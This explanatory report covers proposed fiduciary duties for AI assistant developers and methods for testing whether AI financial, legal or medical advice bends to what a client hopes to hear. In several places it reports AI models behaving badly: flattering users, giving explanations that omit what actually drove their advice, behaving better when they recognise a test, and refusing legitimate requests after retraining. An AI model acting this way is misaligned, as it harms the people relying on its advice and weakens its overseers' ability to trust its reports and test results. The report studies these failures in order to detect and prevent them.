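### The four duties

Lange derives four duties from the relationship. "Candour" here means a fiduciary's duty of disclosure.

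| Duty | What the developer must do | Measures Lange proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Keep its commercial interests from overriding users' interests | Separate the teams that pursue engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour, have outsiders review training, record the reasons for decisions and make identifiable people accountable |
| Care | Make competent decisions, and find out about harm that users can't see for themselves | Monitor for gradual harm across many users, plan when to intervene, and let independent reviewers check any claim that monitoring costs too much |
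| Good faith | Change the assistant only for purposes that users could reasonably expect | Review and record the reasons for major changes, involve users where feasible, and consider giving them a choice |
| Candour | Tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | Stop the assistant from expressing commitments the company won't keep, give notice of major changes, and let users keep their history and leave |

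On Lange's account, a developer that could detect a harmful pattern but doesn't try would breach its duty of care to users. The drawback is that the developer would have to monitor users' conversations more closely, which Lange accepts would give it more power over them. A developer could still design its system to limit monitoring for the sake of privacy, but not to avoid discovering harm.

Lange argues that a warning at sign-up doesn't satisfy the duty of candour, because users forget it or assume it doesn't apply to their current conversation. The assistant must also be candid as it answers. Sycophancy therefore breaches two duties: loyalty, when training puts engagement first, and candour, when the assistant gives a flattering answer.

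### When user satisfaction becomes a conflict

Whether training creates a conflict of loyalty depends on what the developer optimises. Lange sees no conflict in signals that track real benefit to users. One such signal might be whether a tutoring assistant's students learn more. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for benefit, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings reward flattery but does not fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start, because they link the developer's decisions about the assistant to the developer's own gain.

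By that test, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update looks more careless than disloyal, because the company soon withdrew it. Keeping the update because users liked it would have been much worse.

A conflicted decision is a breach even if nobody is harmed. Lange compares it to a trustee investing trust money in a venture she personally profits from, which is wrong even if the venture succeeds. If courts adopted this approach, it could weaken the defence that a user had already made up her mind. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to let disloyal fiduciaries keep a profit by arguing that they would have made it anyway. However, that rule takes away the fiduciary's gains, and the gain from one chatbot subscription is small. To get £72,000 in compensation, the pension client would still have to show that the flattery caused her loss.

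Lange says a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict so that its judgement isn't affected, and if that fails, stop the conflicted activity. The loyalty measures in the table are all ways of neutralising conflicts. Lange expects this to be harder for AI companies than for financial advisers. A firm can stop paying an adviser commission without changing what she knows about investments, but an engagement target may have shaped the model that gives the advice, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

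It isn't entirely clear whether a developer would only have to stop training on retention data or would have to stop offering the assistant. The first reading fits better with Lange's view that loyalty allows a company a commercial interest in engagement, provided that users' interests don't come second. It is also much easier to defend, since withdrawing the assistant would take away its good advice too.

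### Other versions of the idea

TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the idea that online services owe their users fiduciary duties to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between the two had every element of a fiduciary one. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the idea influential. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) sought to protect online privacy without violating the First Amendment. He proposed giving companies such as Facebook and Google duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, like those of doctors and lawyers.

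The duties Balkin proposes concern the information that a company obtains from its users. They could cover a chatbot that used the pension client's profile to work out what she wanted to hear. This is a realistic worry, because profiles made models more sycophantic in two of the studies described earlier. The duties fit less well if the chatbot knew nothing about her and agreed with the view implied by her question.

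*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that Balkin's proposal failed because digital platforms lack three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and vulnerability based on trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages all three. Whether a duty exists would depend on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it.

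On this view, a chatbot's own statements can create the duty. If it told a lonely user that it was as good as a therapist, that would count towards a duty even if the company had never advertised therapy. The company would owe the user loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role its chatbot had taken on, though it wouldn't legally become the user's therapist.

Marks places responsibility on the deployer, while Lange divides it according to what each party controls. If a broker licensed a sycophantic model for its app, Marks would hold the broker responsible. Lange would also hold the developer responsible for its training objectives. The difference hardly matters for ChatGPT, because OpenAI both trains the model and offers it to the public.

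In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, a conference paper and self-described provocation, Erickson (2026) bases the duty on human-like design. Erickson argues that a company that makes its chatbot behave like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities, including disclosing conflicts of interest and protecting privacy. The company could still pursue engagement, but only when that didn't conflict with users' best interests. A chatbot that met this standard would admit uncertainty and "gently challenge the user's impulses".

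Human-like design is a doubtful test for sycophancy, though, because Cheng and colleagues found that machine-like replies can flatter people too. A developer might avoid Erickson's duty by making its chatbot colder but no less flattering. Marks's test is harder to avoid this way because it also considers how much people rely on the system.

### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, made the best-known case against Balkin's model. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the model could cure only a small fraction of the problems, and then "only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining fiduciary law, or both.

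Company law deals fairly well with conflicts between duties to users and duties to shareholders, at least if a statute creates the duty to users. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so they can't use shareholders' interests to justify breaking it. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that companies in finance and healthcare already manage duties to clients and patients, which sometimes override those to shareholders.

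The commercial difficulty is harder to resolve, because a chatbot company that gives unwelcome advice may lose the user, while an asset manager can do so and still collect its fee. Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make people complacent about platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Lange replies that the newer proposal covers only extended use of AI assistants and should supplement regulation. But Lange warns that developers could adopt a few of the measures, claim to have complied and leave the conflict unchanged.

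### Does a mass-market product promise anything?

A company that offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of strangers isn't obviously promising loyalty to each of them. A streaming service also learns its customers' tastes over many years, and people don't consider it their trustee. Lange would answer that an assistant, unlike a streaming service, is presented as acting for the user. That argument is persuasive for ChatGPT Health, where OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records, but much less so when someone uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets.

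It is also unclear who would owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts a human agent, who owes undivided loyalty to one person, with an AI whose behaviour depends on its trainers, hosts, tool providers and users. Lange's rule that whoever has control owes the duty is a sensible reply, but users would struggle to find out who controlled what.

Marks believes courts can start imposing these duties now, because they have long decided case by case whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary. Genasci Smith and colleagues disagree, at least about AI agents. They think the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on developers, because an agency relationship requires the user to directly control the agent's actions. They therefore want Congress to act. Their prediction seems safer, given that courts have had more than ten years to adopt Balkin's idea.

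People suing OpenAI over bad advice have tended to bring more familiar claims. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a woman who blames ChatGPT for defective confidentiality agreements. She is reportedly suing for misrepresentation, failure to warn, breach of contract and violations of consumer law.

Developers would also say that their terms of service disclaim these duties. Marks argues that standard terms shouldn't be able to do so, because a company could otherwise cultivate a user's trust and avoid the responsibility that comes with it. Lange says fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking made through conduct even if a contract denies it.

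English law allows a contract to limit fiduciary duties. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1993), an estate agent didn't tell a seller that the buyer was also buying the house next door. The Privy Council held that the agent's contract defined the extent of its fiduciary duties, and the seller lost. A developer could argue that its terms limit its duties in the same way, so a law meant to prevent this would have to do so expressly.

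### What lawmakers have done

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give AI developers duties to their users that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as "fiduciary-style" and non-waivable. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It does not appear to have advanced since.

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) shows how those duties would work. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user could see. The FTC would enforce the rules and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. But the duties would apply only to agents that people authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50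 million US users. The draft could therefore cover an agent that placed the pension client's order on such a platform, but would not cover a chatbot that only told her the share was a good idea.

State lawmakers have concentrated on other protections. In February, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorted state and federal chatbot legislation into six groups, none of which was a duty of loyalty: transparency, age checks, content safety, licensed services, data protection, and liability.

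Some consumer groups prefer to treat chatbots as products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes a model law that would make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if the companies had been careful. Users wouldn't have to prove an undertaking, but they would have to prove an injury, which Lange's duties don't require. The model law would also ban chatbots from implying that their advice is equivalent to a certified financial fiduciary's. Under Marks's approach, the same implication would help prove that the company owed a fiduciary's duties.

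### Wishes and interests

All these proposals would require loyalty, which can mean doing what a person wants or doing what is good for them. A sycophantic assistant is loyal in the first sense. When the pension client says she wants the share, an assistant that agrees is doing what she wants, but acting in her interests probably means contradicting her.

Warner's draft includes both meanings without ranking them. It bars an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that will cause reasonably foreseeable harm or that is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. If the pension client told such an agent to put 80% of her pension into one share, buying it could break the first rule and refusing could break the second. Since both rules are worded as prohibitions, a cautious provider might decide that doing nothing was safest. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty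 By Design" In Agentic Systems* is similarly ambiguous, because it asks agents to follow "explicit consumer preferences and interests" as if the two always matched.

Human advisers deal with much of this conflict by separating the advice from the decision, as the FCA's guidance on insistent clients does. An AI could do the same by warning the pension client honestly about the risk, even if she hopes for a different answer, and then respecting her choice about what to do with her money.

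Developers would still have to work out what users' interests are. Users can give investment advice a thumbs-up within seconds, but its effect on their retirement may take 20 years to appear, so even a developer that wanted to serve users' interests would mostly have data about their wishes.

There is also a risk of paternalism. Erickson thinks a fiduciary AI asked for the best vape could answer while warning about the risks, since it should be an adviser and not a moral authority. Lange goes further in protecting users' choices. Lange considers it a breach of good faith for a developer to make its assistant push back more often because the developer believes this is better for people, even if it announces the change in advance and expects it to reduce engagement. Lange's reason is that users never authorised the developer to impose its own view of what is good for them.

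Lange's example could be a problem for anyone trying to fix sycophancy, since the usual remedy is an assistant that pushes back more. But the developer in that example has found no pattern of harm. A developer whose tests show that its assistant warns keen users less often has found a fault in the advice, and the duty of care would require it to act. Restoring the warnings wouldn't impose the developer's values on anyone, because keen users would only get the warning that neutral users already get.

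For changes that do rest on the developer's view of users' welfare, Lange suggests considering settings that let users choose. A setting for blunter or gentler answers would pose little danger. A setting that let the pension client turn off warnings about shares she liked would also respect her wishes, but it would make the assistant sycophantic again.

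## How can a firm or regulator test whether AI advice bends to the user's wishes?

A firm or regulator can test for sycophancy by giving an AI the same case twice and changing only what the client seems to want. If the advice reliably changes too, the client's wish has influenced it. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, Eran Kahana describes a version of this test for legal chatbots, and it needs little adaptation for finance or medicine.

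### The same case twice

In Kahana's example, a user asks an AI to assess a letter in two conversations, hinting in only one that she hopes the letter is wrong. The tester compares the AI's conclusions, how confident it sounds, which authorities it cites, how it treats law unfavorable to her and what it recommends. Comparing only the conclusions could miss a difference, because the AI could reach the same conclusion in both conversations and still leave out the most damaging precedent in one of them.

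The tester then changes a fact that should change the answer, such as whether she ever signed the release. Without this step, an AI that gave everyone the same pessimistic answer would get a perfect score.

The same method works for the three clients in the earlier examples:

| Duty | Question | Hint that should not change the answer | Fact that should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Should she put 80% of her pension into one share? | "I'm really hoping you'll say yes." | She has another £1.5 million in savings |
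| Informed consent | Does he need a biopsy? | "I'd love to skip this." | A biopsy last month found the lump harmless |
| Independent judgement | How strong is the builder's claim? | "I can't wait to beat her in court." | The homeowner approved the price in writing |

The duty determines what the tester compares. For the patient, both replies should give the 1-in-10 chance of cancer and explain the danger of waiting. For the builder, both should give similar odds and mention the clause that requires written approval.

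Hints about what the client wants to hear are hard to write, because a remark such as "I could live with a big loss" is also evidence of her risk tolerance. Testers should keep her answers to the risk questionnaire the same in both versions and add to one only a statement of the advice she hopes to get.

According to Kahana, an AI that disagrees by default is as defective as one that agrees automatically. The test therefore needs to include some clients who are right about what they want, such as a young saver who hopes to hear that a cheap, diversified fund suits her. If the AI talks her out of the fund, it fails the test.

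He also counts a refusal as an answer. If the AI advises the neutral client but declines to discuss the same share with the keen one, the keen client's wish has still changed what she gets. Some refusals are correct, such as when a broker's chatbot has no permission to advise on a product, but then it should refuse both clients.

Testers also need to repeat each conversation, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They need to test long conversations as well as single questions. If an AI keeps its warning 95% of the time whenever a client objects, only about 60% of the warnings would be left after ten objections.

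### An example with 400 cases

A firm could, for example, write 400 cases in which a client asks whether an investment is suitable, and run each case through the AI twice, once with a neutral client and once with a client who hopes for a yes.

| | Keen client: suitable | Keen client: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral client: suitable | 116 | 4 | 120 |
| Neutral client: unsuitable | 36 | 244 | 280 |
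| Total | 152 | 248 | 400 |

The AI calls the investment suitable for 30% of the neutral clients and 38% of the keen ones. It changes its verdict towards the client's wish in 36 cases and away from it in 4, a net shift of 32 cases, or 8 percentage points.

Some of those changes may be random. McNemar's test, a check on paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 360 cases where the verdict stayed the same and looks only at the 40 where it changed. If the client's wish made no difference, about half of those 40 changes should go each way, like tosses of a coin. The formula divides the square of the difference between the two counts by their sum:

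(36 − 4)² ÷ (36 + 4) = 1,024 ÷ 40 = 25.6

Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 about one time in 20, and one of 25.6 or more less than once in a million. The continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, would lower the figure to 24.0, which makes no practical difference here. The true net shift is probably between 5 and 11 points.

The calculation assumes 400 separate cases. If the firm had written only 40 cases and run each ten times, a few odd cases could account for most of the changes. Repeated runs are still useful, but the firm should combine them into one result per case before applying the test.

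A high score doesn't show which verdict was right, either. The neutral answer may have been too cautious in some of the 36 cases, so an adviser should judge the client's file without seeing the hint. The AI is still faulty where the keen client got the better answer, because a suitability verdict shouldn't depend on how excited the client sounded.

Reading 800 answers takes time, so firms will probably use other AI models to grade most of them, but those models might be sycophantic too. For their legal benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges and did not use any judge to grade a model from the same company. A firm could do the same, remove the client's hint before grading, and have people check a sample.

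### Severity and vulnerable clients

The 8-point shift treats a client who buys a slightly expensive fund the same as one who loses most of her pension. One solution is to give more weight to the changes that could do more damage. In this invented comparison, Model A is the one from the example above and Model B is a competitor that the firm tested on the same cases:

| Possible harm | Weight | Changed verdicts, Model A | Changed verdicts, Model B |
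|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 28 | 58 |
| Serious | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Ruinous | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Total changes | | 40 | 60 |
| Weighted score | | 148 | 68 |

Model B changes its verdict more often, counting changes in both directions, but three cases make Model A more dangerous. Subtracting the changes in one direction from those in the other makes sense when checking for chance, but not when measuring harm, because one client missing a good investment doesn't offset another client's ruin.

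The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the result. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, Model A would score 55 and Model B 62, so Model B would look worse. A firm should choose its weights before it sees the results and keep the raw counts so that a regulator can try different weights.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 40 of the 400 clients are vulnerable, perhaps because they recently lost a partner. If they account for 16 of the 36 changes towards the client's wish and none of the changes in the other direction, the net shift is 40 points for vulnerable clients and about 4 points for everybody else. A compliance officer who saw only the overall 8-point shift would miss this difference. Firms may need to make vulnerable clients a larger share of the test than of their customer base, because 40 is a small number to draw conclusions from.

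Some vulnerable clients don't argue, so a firm could also replay each case with four kinds of client (cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial) while keeping the facts the same, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### After a failed test

If a model fails, Kahana advises the developer to hold it back, train it against the drift, watch for the problem once the model is in use, and escalate live conversations that show it. How far a firm needs to go depends on what the AI can do to a client.

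If the test found cases of ruinous advice, the obvious choice is to hold the system back. If the AI is already advising clients, the firm should also check the advice it has given. Under the Consumer Duty, a UK firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm must take appropriate action, which may include compensation.

Developers mostly have to do the retraining, because a broker that licenses a model usually can't change much beyond its instructions. Whoever retrains the model should then test it on new cases, since it may have learned to handle the old ones without becoming any less sycophantic. They also need to repeat the cases in which the client is right, because when Chen and colleagues trained models to refuse illogical medical requests, the models also refused some legitimate ones.

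A firm can also make the assessment outside the conversation. Ordinary software could calculate the pension client's ability to bear losses from her age, savings and income, and the language model would only explain the result. The model might still flatter her, but it could no longer raise her score because she objected. This works less well for a legal claim, which nobody can reduce to a formula.

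A firm or regulator can also restrict what the AI may do, as Utah did by limiting its prescribing AI to a short list of acne treatments. A broker could let its AI assistant discuss diversified funds but not individual shares.

Warnings and delays help most just before a step that is hard to undo. Kahana proposes that a legal AI slow down and raise the counterarguments before it drafts a document for filing. A hospital assistant could likewise repeat the risk of cancer before it cancels a biopsy, and an investing app could wait a day before placing a large order. Users who have made up their minds may click past the warnings and wait out the delays, so the firm should measure whether these steps change any decisions.

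The most expensive remedy is human review. A firm could sensibly review any conversation in which the AI changes its verdict even though the client has supplied no new facts. If a firm had 12,000 advice conversations a month and this happened in 9% of them, staff would have 1,080 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, that would take 270 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees. Reviewers should read the client's facts before the conversation, because an enthusiastic client can sway them too.

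### What records would prove compliance?

UK firms need evidence of their testing as well as good results. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends that firms test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and document their monitoring, their tests and how they fixed any problems. For individual advice, a firm would need to keep at least:

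- the whole conversation, including any answer the AI later withdrew;
- the exact model version, its settings and the firm's standing instructions;
- the client's facts at the time, with every change to her risk score;
- the reasons for the recommendation, and the name of anyone who reviewed it.

An investigator would need the first three to rerun the conversation with the client's hopes removed. In the pension case, those three would also show the sudden rise in the client's risk score.

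A model can give a convincing explanation for its advice that leaves out what actually influenced it, as GPT-5.2 often did when it had a slanted profile of the user. The record should therefore connect the recommendation to specific facts about the client and the rule the firm applied, so that a reviewer can check the recommendation without relying on the model's explanation.

A firm's records may also outlast the model that gave the advice. US brokers have to keep the customer information behind a recommendation for six years, and UK and EU investment firms generally keep their records for at least five. If a firm waits for a complaint before testing, the developer may already have retired the model, so the firm should test every version while it is available and save the results.

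Keeping every conversation puts clients' privacy at risk, because the records contain details about their health, debts and families. Data protection law requires UK and EU firms to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A firm can do most of its routine testing with invented clients instead.

### The FCA's testing services

The FCA helps firms test AI in two ways. It says its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to use AI with real customers. A technical partner, Advai, works with the firms in live testing.

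The FCA's first live-testing group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more firms, including Barclays, UBS and Scottish Widows, joined in April 2026 (Tuahene, 2026, *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI*). Some of this work resembles the pension case. The first group looked at uses such as financial advice and help with debt, and the second is testing AI-enabled targeted support for investments (Financial Reporter, *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*).

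The second group's tests are due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA promised in *FS25/5* (2025) to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA does not appear to have said whether any of the firms tested for sycophancy. The report would be much more useful if it included paired results from real products, even if it did not name the firms.

When the FCA (2026) announced the second group, it also promised a report on good and poor practice by the end of the year. It published those examples on 19 October and updated them on its website on 1 December. EconoTimes reports that they cover test results across different customer groups. Comparing those results would reveal the 40-point shift among vulnerable clients. The examples add no new requirements, but Latham & Watkins, in an analysis published by LawFuel, advise firms to compare each of their AI uses with the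 examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

An earlier FCA review, which wasn't about AI, gives some idea of how much testing is enough. After surveying 38 firms in September 2025, the FCA praised those that tested their communications before and after launch, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*. The FCA also said testing should be proportionate to a firm's size. A small advice firm probably doesn't need to write 400 cases, but it could ask its supplier for paired results and try 20 itself.

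### Why a good result may not last

Some models can sometimes distinguish test conversations from real ones, and may behave better when they do. Invented clients often state their age, savings and goals in one neat paragraph, while a real client may not mention her mortgage until the ninth message. Testers can make their cases messier or adapt real conversations after removing personal details. They can also compare test results with live use. If the AI changes its verdict without any new facts for 2% of test clients but 9% of real ones, the test probably isn't realistic enough.

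A test result applies only to the model version tested. Mills notes that outcomes are harder to test when models change quickly, and counts more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, when his review was published. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. A firm that tested every three months could have missed OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4o update. Firms should repeat the full test after every known update and run a small set of cases daily to catch unannounced ones.

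### No official pass mark

No regulator in the United States, the UK or the EU appears to have decided how large a shift in AI advice is acceptable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material relevant to AI in financial services within 18 months, but a firm that measures an 8-point shift still has no official threshold to compare it with.

The lack of a standard could also become a problem in court. Nippon Life wants a court to order OpenAI to stop practising law. Kahana argues that OpenAI could obey only by redesigning ChatGPT, and that a court could not administer such an order without measurable criteria, which judges are poorly placed to write.

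Requiring zero changed verdicts would be a poor standard, because even an AI that ignored the client's wishes would sometimes vary its answers at random. Requiring zero makes more sense for ruinous changes, but a test can miss them. If a firm tests 400 cases and finds no ruinous change, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 750 people among 100,000 clients.

Human advisers might provide a fairer benchmark. A regulator could extend the method that Mullainathan and colleagues used by sending mystery shoppers to both licensed advisers and an AI. It would need only pairs of shoppers with identical finances, one in each pair sounding keen to buy, so it could run the test without the developer's permission or access to the model's code.
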